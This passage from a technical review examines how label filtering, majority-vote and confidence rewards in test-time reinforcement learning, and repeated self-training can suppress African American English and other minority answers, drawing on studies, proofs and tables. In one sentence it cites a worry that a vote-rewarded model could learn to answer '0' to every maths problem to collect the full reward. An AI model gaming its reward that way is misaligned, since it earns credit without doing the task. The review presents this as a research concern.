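| Training data | Correlation between AAE and the "toxic" label | Non-toxic AAE tweets flagged as toxic | Tweets by African American authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.41 | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
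| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Easiest third | 0.53 | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Hardest third | 0.29 | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| All tweets, some AAE labels changed | 0.35 | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Keeping the tweets with the most predictable labels strengthened the link between AAE and toxicity in the data, probably because the model had already learned to associate the two. That would make the labels of AAE tweets easy to predict when they were "toxic" and hard to predict when they were "non-toxic". The effect on the trained model is less certain, because the 19.5% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, about the size of the increase. The filtering also discarded two thirds of the data, far more than ordinary label cleaning does.

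For the last row, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite AAE tweets in the English typical of white users. If a tweet was labeled "toxic" but a classifier rated the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the label. They changed 954 of the 8,260 "toxic" labels on AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. Still, the result suggests that many of the original labels were wrong in a way that depended on dialect. The original test labels probably have the same problem, so the error rates in the table are approximate.

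### When most of the flagged labels are in one class

*Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* (Shevchenko and Bruches, May 2026) compares Confident Learning and Dataset Cartography on three Russian datasets. Shevchenko and Bruches deleted every example that a method flagged, retrained the model, and compared it with one trained after deleting the same number of examples at random. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a class's examples that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. The figures below average F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

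| Dataset | Method | Examples deleted | F1 with all data | F1 after filtering | F1 after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts (49,123 examples) | Confident Learning | 3.8% | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 |
| | Cartography | 9.3% | 0.935 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| RuCoLA, acceptable sentences (8,524) | Confident Learning | 18.4% | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 |
| | Cartography | 14.5% | 0.664 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
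| TERRa, whether one text implies another (2,337) | Confident Learning | 35.5% | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 |
| | Cartography | 11.0% | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Raters marked the sentences in RuCoLA as acceptable or unacceptable Russian. Confident Learning flagged 1,567 of these labels, 1,289 of which were "unacceptable". Cartography flagged 1,234, of which 1,160 were "unacceptable". The unacceptable class is the smaller one, so it has fewer than 4,262 sentences. Confident Learning therefore removed more than 30% of the unacceptable class and less than 7% of the acceptable class.

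This shows that a filter can delete mostly from one class, even when each class has its own threshold, as in Confident Learning. A dialect within a class has even less protection because it has no threshold of its own. If harmless AAE messages have an average probability of 0.4 for "not offensive" and harmless SAE messages have 0.9, the same thresholds apply to both, and those thresholds depend mostly on the larger group.

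The comparison can't show that the filters were biased. The classes are kinds of label, not groups of speakers, and the results don't break the deletions down by the raters' dialects. Nobody reread the flagged sentences, so the "unacceptable" labels may have been wrong more often. The F1 figures are also inconclusive. Deleting the flagged sentences lowered F1 less than deleting random ones, which suggests that they were worse training material than average, but the model did best when no sentences were deleted. Each figure comes from one training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

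### Raters' backgrounds and their judgements of AAE

The makeup of the majority matters because raters with different backgrounds judge AAE differently. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts, then had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Raters who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. In the first study, 85% of the raters were white and 13% were Black, so a majority vote would mostly reflect white raters' opinions.

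Dorn and colleagues compared how three speakers of African American English (AAE) and nine other raters labelled emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The other raters' judgements depended more on AAE features that involve profanity. SpanEmo, a popular emotion detector, did much worse on AAE when the AAE speakers' labels served as the reference. It predicted anger in 60% of the AAE tweets that those speakers had labelled as having no anger, compared with 25% for tweets with few AAE features. If a developer cleaned labels with SpanEmo's predictions, many of the AAE speakers' "no anger" labels would look like errors. Dorn and colleagues call the AAE speakers' labels "silver" rather than "gold" because three people can't speak for everyone who uses AAE.

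Outsiders can overestimate or underestimate harm, depending on which group a post targets. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did, but rated content about Asian people as less toxic. The groups targeted by the posts may differ from the groups whose dialect the posts use.

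### Training on every rater's labels

A developer can also skip the vote and train a model to predict each rater's label separately. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, did this with 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, usually three to a post. Their model processes the text once, then uses a separate output layer for each rater. For the message "you a fool", such a model could learn to predict "not offensive" for the two AAE speakers and "offensive" for the other eight raters.

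A majority vote over the model's 18 predictions scored an F1 of 59.5 out of 100 against the raters' majority label, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on that label. Keeping the dissenting labels therefore also improved predictions of the majority's opinion, and it added less than 10% to the training time. Majority labels can be inconsistent because different raters may judge two posts that contain the same phrase. Each rater's own labels may be more regular and so easier to learn.

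On Reddit posts labelled for six emotions, however, the multi-rater model beat the ordinary one on only two of them. It did better on four when Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues left out raters with fewer than 1,000 labels, though the ranges of the scores largely overlapped. An output layer needs many examples, and a dataset with only a few AAE speakers may not have enough. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree, which might help by pooling similar raters' labels.

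*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose opinions count. Its model predicts how a particular rater would score a comment, using the text, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to. The developer specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of them Black women. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, and combines the predictions into a verdict.

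The raters scored comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. An ordinary model trained on combined labels had an average error of 0.87 points for white raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.60 and 0.65, nearly closing the gap between the groups. Across all raters, the average error was 0.90 for the ordinary model, 0.81 for a jury model given only the raters' groups, and 0.61 for the full jury model, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. Two AAE speakers on a jury might therefore vote differently, which fits the argument in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs, that people in the same identity group often disagree.

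Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters, and the juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary model's on 14% of comments. The choice of raters therefore affects the verdicts, but the experiment does not show which verdicts were better, and it recorded race rather than dialect.

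### Is the dissent a mistake?

According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), machine-learning researchers long assumed that each example has one true label. On this view, most disagreement is error, and cleaning reduces it. The TERRa result supports this, since deleting a selected third of the data slightly improved the model, while deleting a random third made it much worse. Raters also misunderstand unfamiliar dialects. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a rater without detailed criteria reported a confidence of 2 out of 5 because much of the AAE was hard to understand. A rater with criteria and five hours of training reported 4.5, despite not being a native speaker. Some disagreement about AAE therefore probably comes from poor instructions, although these ratings measure confidence rather than accuracy.

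Other researchers regard part of the disagreement as information about how people read a text. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human judgements about model answers, the kind of data developers use to build reward models. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error. Gordon and colleagues cite a toxicity task in which a classifier's chance of scoring a toxic comment above a harmless one fell from 0.95 to 0.73 once the test counted minority labels.

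Both positions can be right about different labels, but a model's confidence is poor evidence for telling those labels apart. Confidence drops on both wrong labels and unpopular ones, and it can miss plain errors. Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, gave random labels to up to 30% of a set of sentence pairs. At 30%, a score that drops below zero when a text makes its own label less likely caught only 6% of the wrong labels. On a set of small photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors flagged by Confident Learning didn't match the ones people recognised.

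A rater's other labels help show whether a dissenting label is a careless mistake. If two raters each mislabel one message in ten at random, both will mislabel the same message about once in a hundred. If they both dissent on 15 of 20 AAE messages but hardly ever on SAE ones, carelessness can't explain it. Another test is to show raters the same message again some weeks later, because a careless rater will often change the answer. Gordon and colleagues report that, even after allowing for such inconsistency, over a third of raters on average disagree with any verdict that a comment is toxic.

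A rater who consistently disagrees with the others can still be wrong. One rater might click "not offensive" every time, and another might always mistake AAE grammar for rudeness. Including a few messages that everyone finds abusive will expose the first rater, and asking for reasons helps identify the second. *VariErr NLI* (2024) collects an explanation with every label to separate errors from plausible readings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the resulting data to test whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or lasting differences between individuals.

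A developer can also give the raters the information they lacked and ask again. In the 2019 experiment, for example, raters were told a tweet's likely dialect. If most of the eight now call "you a fool" harmless, the original majority label was wrong. If they still find it offensive and the two AAE speakers still don't, the disagreement is real, and deleting either side's labels would misrepresent it.

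## Majority votes and confidence used as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For maths problems, the program normally compares each answer with an answer key. Answer keys are expensive to produce, and some problems don't have one, so researchers have tried scoring answers by how well they agree with the model's other answers or how confident the model is in them.

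Unlike a filter, a reward for agreement has no cut-off. In the invented example about John's school trip, only six of ten runs on the AAE version agreed on the right answer, 100, so the filter dropped it. A reward for agreement treats 100 as correct because it is the most common answer, and rewarding the six runs that gave it makes the model more likely to give 100 next time. This helps with AAE here, but when the most common answer is wrong, training makes the correct answer less likely.

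### Rewards without an answer key

The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (2025). The name refers to training on the questions the model has to answer, without seeing their answers. The model samples $N$ solutions to a question, and a program extracts the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and finds the most common one, $\hat{a}$. Each solution then earns

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

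Many implementations then apply group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes each solution's reward, subtracts the average reward for all solutions to the same question, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training then makes solutions with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

Suppose nine of ten solutions agree. The average reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each of the nine gets +0.33 and the other gets −3. If instead only three agree and the other seven all differ, the three get +1.53 each and the seven get −0.65 each. Each agreeing solution is therefore reinforced more than four times as strongly when three agree as when nine do.

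Weak majorities are also the least reliable. *RESTRAIN* (2025) sampled 32 answers per question from a 4-billion-parameter model and found that the most common answer's chance of being right fell almost linearly with its vote count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when consensus is weak. This may affect AAE questions more, since all seven models in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* gave more varied answers in AAE than in SAE.

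Other methods skip the vote and reward confidence. Intuitor rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. RENT rewards low entropy, so a solution scores well if the model had few plausible next tokens at each step. Others reward the average log probability of a solution's tokens, or the probability of the whole solution.

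Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, reward a solution whose intermediate steps already point to its final answer. They were worried that models rewarded by majority vote would learn to get the reward without solving the problem. For example, a model that answers "0" to every maths problem always matches the majority of its own answers, so it receives the full reward.

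### The gains that made it popular

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, compared three of these methods on four small models. They trained the models on maths problems and averaged accuracy over seven tests of maths, code and science. (A different Yang wrote *The Dialect Tax*.)

| Model | Before training | TTRL | RENT | Intuitor | Trained with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
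| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7% | 43.1% | 38.6% | 39.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7% | 46.1% | 44.7% | 44.8% | 47.1% |

TTRL improved all four models, and on the two smallest it did about as well as training with an answer key. The confidence rewards did better than TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B but barely helped the Llama models.

Gains on a single maths test can be much larger. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Huang and Li, 2026) reports that TTRL raised a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The same model fell from 27.8% to 26.1% on the science questions of GPQA. Some of the improvement in maths may be superficial, since *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that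 traces early gains to learning the expected answer format. Gains can be tiny on broader material. In *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026), TTRL raised scores by an average of 0.59% relative to the untrained model across 17 tests that combine images and text.

*TTRL* reports that a model trained this way can become more accurate than the vote that trained it. One reason is that a wrong vote still produces some correct rewards. If three of ten solutions agree on a wrong answer and the other seven are wrong in different ways, those seven correctly earn nothing. But a correct answer also earns nothing if it isn't the most common one. In an example from Du and colleagues, a wrong answer gets seven votes and the right one gets four, so all four correct solutions earn nothing.

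### How a minority answer loses the vote

Someone in Sydney asks a model which month summer begins in. Suppose the model says June with probability 0.6 and December with probability 0.4 (invented figures). With nine samples, December needs at least five votes to win:

$$P(\text{December wins}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.4^k\, 0.6^{9-k} \approx 0.27$$

The less common answer's chance of winning the vote drops to 15% with 25 samples and to about 2% with 101. More samples make the vote a more accurate measure of what the model usually says, which lowers the chance of winning for any answer it gives less often. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) makes the general point that an answer with a low starting probability has an exponentially small chance of winning.

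An answer needs more than half the probability to win the vote only when it has a single rival. An answer with probability 0.4 would win nearly every time in a large sample if the other 0.6 were spread evenly over six answers. The result depends on how probable the strongest rival is, and therefore on what kind of mistake the model makes. In John's problem, random slips scatter over many numbers, so 100 still wins even if the model is right only four times in ten. If the model regularly misreads the AAE sentence about the school paying half, the errors concentrate on 250, which can then outvote 100. Answers that differ by region face the same problem, because most of the training text may give the same rival answer.

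### What one training step does

To see how far a lost vote moves the model, take a simplified training step. It chooses new probabilities $p(a)$ that earn a high average reward without straying too far from a reference model:

$$\max_{p}\; \sum_a p(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a p(a) \ln\frac{p(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if nothing changes and grows as $p$ moves away from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum satisfies the following equation for every answer, with the same constant $\lambda$ throughout:

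$$r(a) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for the new probability $p'(a)$ gives

$$p'(a) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

If June wins the vote and $\beta = 1$, June's weight is multiplied by $e$, about 2.72, and December's stays the same. December's probability falls to $0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 \times 2.72)$, or about 0.20.

If the developer replaces the reference with the newly trained model, the next round's multiplication starts from 0.20. If the reference remains the original model, the multiplication starts from 0.4 again and gives the same result. The table shows the values for December over three rounds, assuming that June wins every vote. The last column shows the effect of keeping the original reference but dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

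| Round | Reference updated each time | Reference fixed | Reference fixed, rewards normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.0003 |

Four proofs published in 2026 do not all agree on where this process ends, mainly because they make different assumptions about the step.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PowerFlow*, update the reference every time, as in the first column. They prove that the model converges to whichever single answer was most likely at the start, while every other answer falls to zero. They average the reward over all possible samples, so December gets some reward from the samples in which it would have won the vote. With nine samples, December therefore falls more slowly at first, to 0.29 and then 0.16, but it still ends at zero. A similar conclusion by He and colleagues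 depends on assuming that the majority answer never changes.

The second column is the case that Kaya and colleagues analyse. They prove that, with a fixed reference, the starting favourite keeps its lead and a correct minority answer falls below its starting probability, but further rounds don't push it lower. The first drop can still be large. If $\beta$ is 0.1 instead of 1, the first step alone takes December from 0.4 to 0.00003. The proof of no further decline requires raw rewards and a constant $\beta$. Normalising the rewards has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by their standard deviation, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain of June. The penalty in the third column therefore weakens every round, and December keeps falling.

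In practice, a vote uses a limited number of samples, so the less likely answer can win by luck. Kaya and colleagues calculate that an answer with a starting probability of at least 0.75 has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most likely answer through ten rounds of 32 samples. For an answer that starts at 0.6, the same formula gives a lower bound of only about 17%.

Yang and colleagues have no reference penalty at all. They group all the wrong answers together as one rival and follow the probability $p$ of the correct answer when the model draws an odd number of samples $K$, of which $C$ are correct:

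$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p)\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{sign}\!\left(C - \tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The right-hand side is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. It is zero at exactly one half, but this equilibrium is unstable, so $p$ rises toward 1 from 0.51 and falls toward 0 from 0.49. With two candidates, this matches the result of Chen and colleagues. With more, the one-half threshold is too high, because in practice the wrong votes are not all for the same answer.

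Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with a model that is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the other half, for an average of 55%. After enough training on its own votes, it always gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so its average drops to 50%.

A rising average can hide the same split. Suppose the model starts at 60% on nine-tenths of the questions and at 40% on the remaining tenth, from a minority group. If each question has two possible answers, the first group goes to 100% and the second to zero. The overall score rises from 58% to 90%, while the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100. The reward therefore amplifies bias in the strict sense, even though it doesn't refer to either group.

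These proofs all describe where training leads from a given starting point. They don't cover how often the model's initially favoured answer is correct, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers have lacked a formal framework for that question.

### How long real training runs last

Real training takes many small steps and adjusts parameters that all questions share, so the formulas are only a guide. The most thorough experiments are by He et al., who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 maths problems. Each step used 64 problems with eight samples each, so one pass through the data took about 270 steps.

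At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the answer key. Later the model agreed with itself more and more while its accuracy fell. The number of samples made a clear difference:

| Samples per question | Outcome in one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer | No collapse |

Using 32 votes instead of eight gives a better estimate of the model's most common answer, but He and colleagues explain that it also strengthens the push towards that answer, whether or not it is correct. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the training data.

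Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.005$ delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. He et al. attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty, which made training swing back and forth. Another possible reason is that, under the update formula, this value of $\beta$ lets the odds of the favourite answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$ in one full step, so the penalty barely restrains the update.

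They also compared majority voting with four confidence rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly. Self-certainty stayed stable at every sample count they tried, but it improved the model very little.

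A Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen2.5 base model by step 200, while a Qwen model with extra supervised training stayed stable throughout. Larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, perhaps because it learned the errors in the votes faster. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the step counts are weak evidence of when a leading model of late 2026 would fail.

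*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in such runs the correct answer often survives for a while as a competitive minority before training eliminates it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain a larger share of the vote each round. Checking answers with an outside tool or letting different models vote for each other can break this loop.

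### Getting better while staying wrong

Small training sets appear much safer. When He and colleagues trained a model for 600 steps, it collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. They conclude that the method suits its original use, adapting a model to a small set of test questions.

One experiment by He and colleagues is worrying for minority groups. They picked 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, and the model's votes were increasingly concentrated on wrong answers. Yet its scores rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems. He and colleagues present this as good news, since training on wrong labels did no general damage. But if those 32 problems had been the ones that mattered to a particular group of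 users, the rising scores would have hidden a complete failure for that group.

Training on one problem at a time gave similar results. With a reward based on the average log probability of a solution's tokens, 22 of 25 problems kept their original status, right or wrong, after 100 rounds. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Learning can spread from one problem to another. He et al. trained the model separately on each of six problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong, and two other problems went from wrong to right. Those two had also gone from wrong to right in the single-problem test, where the model's most confident solution was usually already correct. Training on one problem can therefore bring out a correct answer the model already favours on another, but the experiment doesn't show that training can bring out an answer to which the model gives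 low probability.

### Carrying the result over to dialects and regions

These experiments used mathematics, code, science and general reasoning, where each question has one right answer for everybody. Zhang and colleagues also tested on commonsense questions, which have a single answer key too. None of the experiments compared dialects or regions, so applying the results to dialect speakers is an inference that is sound only under certain conditions.

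The inference is strongest when the model's most likely answer suits the majority but a different answer is right for some users. The question about summer meets both conditions. Suppose a tenth of the people who ask it live in the southern hemisphere, and the model answers "December" a tenth of the time. Training on majority votes would eliminate the "December" answers. It would also eliminate answers that explain the difference between the hemispheres, unless that was already the most common answer. But if the user mentions Sydney and the model then favours December, the vote reinforces December.

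For arithmetic in AAE, the result of training depends on which answer the model gives most often at the start. The right answer is the same in both dialects, so a vote helps wherever that answer is already the most common, even by a small margin. Under the simplified formulas with a moving reference, accuracy after long training equals the share of questions whose most common answer was right at the start. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its samples on SAE problems and 53% on AAE problems, and its most common answer is right on 68% of the SAE problems and 60% of the AAE problems. Training would raise its accuracy to 68% and 60%, so speakers of both dialects would benefit, and the gap would grow only from seven points to eight.

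Practice on SAE problems could also carry over to the AAE versions, in which case the proofs would be too pessimistic about AAE. The same effect could do harm on questions whose answers differ by region, because a model that has learned to answer "June" more confidently in general may also give that answer more often to people in Sydney.

A vote on final answers gives the same reward to an AAE solution and an SAE solution that both end in 100, but a reward based on average log probability doesn't treat them equally. If solutions show the same 0.56-nat gap per token as the problem texts in *The Dialect Tax*, and half of the correct ones are in AAE, a single step with $\beta = 1$ would cut the AAE share of correct solutions to about 36% without changing how often the model is right.

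The closest evidence on matters of opinion comes from votes among people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how different demographic groups judge whether content is safe. For most groups, it found patterns of content that the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn those objections. However, a model's samples don't necessarily represent public opinion and may leave out a minority opinion altogether. Even a reward for less common answers could not reinforce an opinion missing from the samples.

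## Self-training over repeated rounds

In self-training, the model from one round labels the data for the next and often selects which examples to keep. If the first model performs badly on a group, the filter can keep a smaller share of that group's correct answers, and a larger share of the answers it keeps can be wrong. If the second model then does worse on that group than the first, or improves less on it than on the majority, the third round starts with a wider gap between the group and the majority.

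### One round

In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) analysed how a single round affects groups that start with different levels of accuracy. They studied semi-supervised learning, where a developer has a few examples with human labels and many without. A first model learns from the labelled examples and assigns pseudo-labels to the rest, and a second model then trains on everything. Their theory has no confidence cut-off, so it covers the harm from wrong labels but not the harm from missing examples.

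For any one group, they prove that with probability at least $1-\alpha$

$$\text{error after self-training} \;\le\; \bar\eta \;+\; P(\tilde Y \neq \tilde Y^{*}) \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\alpha)}{N}}$$

The first term, $\bar\eta$, is the first model's error rate on the group multiplied by the share of examples without a human label. The second term comes from pseudo-labels that spread their probability over several answers, and it nearly disappears when the developer converts each pseudo-label to a single answer. The third term shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows.

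With 10,000 examples per group and $\alpha = 0.05$, the third term is about 0.03. If nearly all the examples are unlabelled, and the first model gets 10% of one group wrong and 30% of another, the upper limits on error after self-training are roughly 13% and 33%, still about 20 points apart. The real errors can be lower. Zhu and colleagues call their two-step version a worst case, because practical methods revise the pseudo-labels many times during training.

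They measure who gains with the benefit ratio, which divides a group's gain from self-training by the gain it would have had if people had labelled everything:

$$\mathrm{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy on the group. In an invented example, self-training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 66% on SAE questions and from 53% to 56% on AAE questions, while full human labels would have raised it to 70% and 68%. The benefit ratio is then 0.6 for SAE and 0.2 for AAE. Both groups improved, but AAE speakers got a smaller share of the improvement that human labels would have given them. A ratio of 1 means self-training did as well as human labels, and a negative ratio means it lowered accuracy on the group.

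The bound also gives a rough forecast of the ratio:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{BR}} = 1 - \frac{\bar\eta}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\alpha)}{N_{L}}} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\alpha)}{N}}$$

$N_L$ is the number of labelled examples that help the model with the group, and $\Delta$ is the value of having more data. With 100 labelled examples out of 10,000, $\Delta$ is about 0.27. A group with 10% wrong pseudo-labels has a forecast ratio of 0.62, and one with 30% has −0.13, because the harm from the wrong labels outweighs the value of the extra examples. Examples from one group can also help the model with another. If training on SAE arithmetic also improves the model's AAE arithmetic, the effective number of AAE examples is larger than the number of AAE texts.

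### Who gained in the experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested three semi-supervised methods on images and text. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on cars started high and rose steadily, while accuracy on dogs started low and stayed there. When some classes had only 12 labelled photographs instead of 25, accuracy on dogs fell. Among Yahoo! Answers questions, topics that started with higher accuracy also benefited more. Except in the run with uneven labels, all the groups were the same size, so having fewer examples doesn't explain why some did worse.

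CIFAR-100 is a better analogy for dialect because its groups are not the labels the model learns. The model learned 20 broad categories, and Zhu and colleagues then checked its accuracy on the five finer kinds of object within each. Some kinds had negative ratios. Similarly, the examples labeled "offensive" or "correct" can include a dialect that the label doesn't identify.

They also used comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, which records the race of the people a comment mentions. It doesn't record who wrote the comment, so the results concern text about a group and say nothing direct about text by its members. With 400 labelled comments and no correction for group size, the benefit ratios were:

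| Race mentioned in the comment | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 25% | 27% |
| Black | 22% | −8% |
| Latin | 28% | −14% |
| White | −10% | 29% |

Three of the eight ratios are negative, including the one for comments that mention white people. For comments about Black and Latin people, self-training made the model better at spotting toxic comments and worse at recognising harmless ones. For comments about white people, it did the reverse. One would expect this if the first model tended slightly to associate some races with toxicity and the second model learned that tendency from the pseudo-labels.

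The individual figures are noisy, though. The ratio for toxic comments about white people went from −10% to +34% when Zhu and colleagues changed only how often each group's labelled comments appeared in training. With 800 labels and balanced groups, none of the eight ratios was negative. The image results, which cover more groups, are better evidence that groups with a strong start benefit more.

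### Five rounds of the same filter

A confidence filter adds the other loss, the missing examples. In one round it multiplies the odds that a correct answer comes from the minority by the ratio of the two retention rates, which was 0.71 for Swahili against English when Yao and colleagues tested gpt-6-luna. If the ratio $r$ is the same in every round, and each new pool has the same mix as the examples that the filter last kept, the minority's share $\pi_n$ after $n$ rounds satisfies

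$$\frac{\pi_n}{1-\pi_n} = \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}\; r^{\,n}$$

A 10% share means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying these odds by 0.71 in each of five rounds gives 0.020, so the minority ends with about 2% of the correct answers. The odds roughly halve every two rounds.

This is a calculation; nobody has measured a dialect's share through five rounds of filtering. The result depends heavily on what happens between rounds, so the table varies those assumptions while keeping the same 10% starting share and the same first round.

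| What happens after the first round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pool mirrors what the filter kept, and the ratio stays at 0.71 | 7.3% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| The same, but the ratio drops by 0.05 a round | 7.3% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| The same, but the ratio rises by 0.07 a round | 7.3% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| Half of each pool is fresh human data with a 10% minority share | 7.3% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
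| The developer filters the original pool again each time | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The last row matters because many developers have a fixed collection of recordings or web pages and go through all of it again in every round, so an example rejected in one round can be accepted in a later one. *A Novel Self-training Approach for Low-resource Speech Recognition* (2023) describes such a system for Punjabi, which relabels the entire set of unlabelled recordings. The pool shrinks from round to round only if the developer discards rejected examples or the model generates the next pool itself. A model trained on less AAE will probably generate less of it, so the first row fits self-generated data best.

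The ratio of the minority group's retention rate to the majority's is unlikely to stay constant. With fewer minority examples to learn from, the model may become less confident about the ones that remain, which lowers the ratio. Other factors can raise it, such as a looser cut-off. The Punjabi system starts with a cut-off of 0.5 on a normalised confidence score, which can go below zero, and lowers it in steps to −2.5. As the cut-off loosens, both groups' retention rates approach 100% and the ratio approaches 1.

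*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Driven Self-Training* (2020) instead keeps one threshold for every round, while adapting a recogniser from Wall Street Journal recordings to TED talks. In its tests, training on filtered pseudo-labels gave a word error rate of 26.8%, compared with 27.7% when using all of them. But a fixed threshold doesn't hold the ratio constant, because self-training can inflate a model's confidence, as Jang and colleagues found. If that happens in both groups, more answers from each, both correct and incorrect, will clear the threshold.

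The ratio can also rise if the next round's pool resembles the minority examples that survived the first. Those are the examples the model found easiest, perhaps AAE sentences with standard spelling and only one dialect feature, so a pool like them passes the filter more easily. The minority's share then stabilizes, as in the third row, but this should worry a developer because the surviving text contains less of what made the dialect distinct.

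### Sampling or picking the likeliest answer

In practice a model's outputs also mix with new human data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses this case, starting with the example of a program that tags photographs. Some people post photos with the program's tags and others write their own. The developer later collects both kinds from the web, adds them to the training data and retrains the program.

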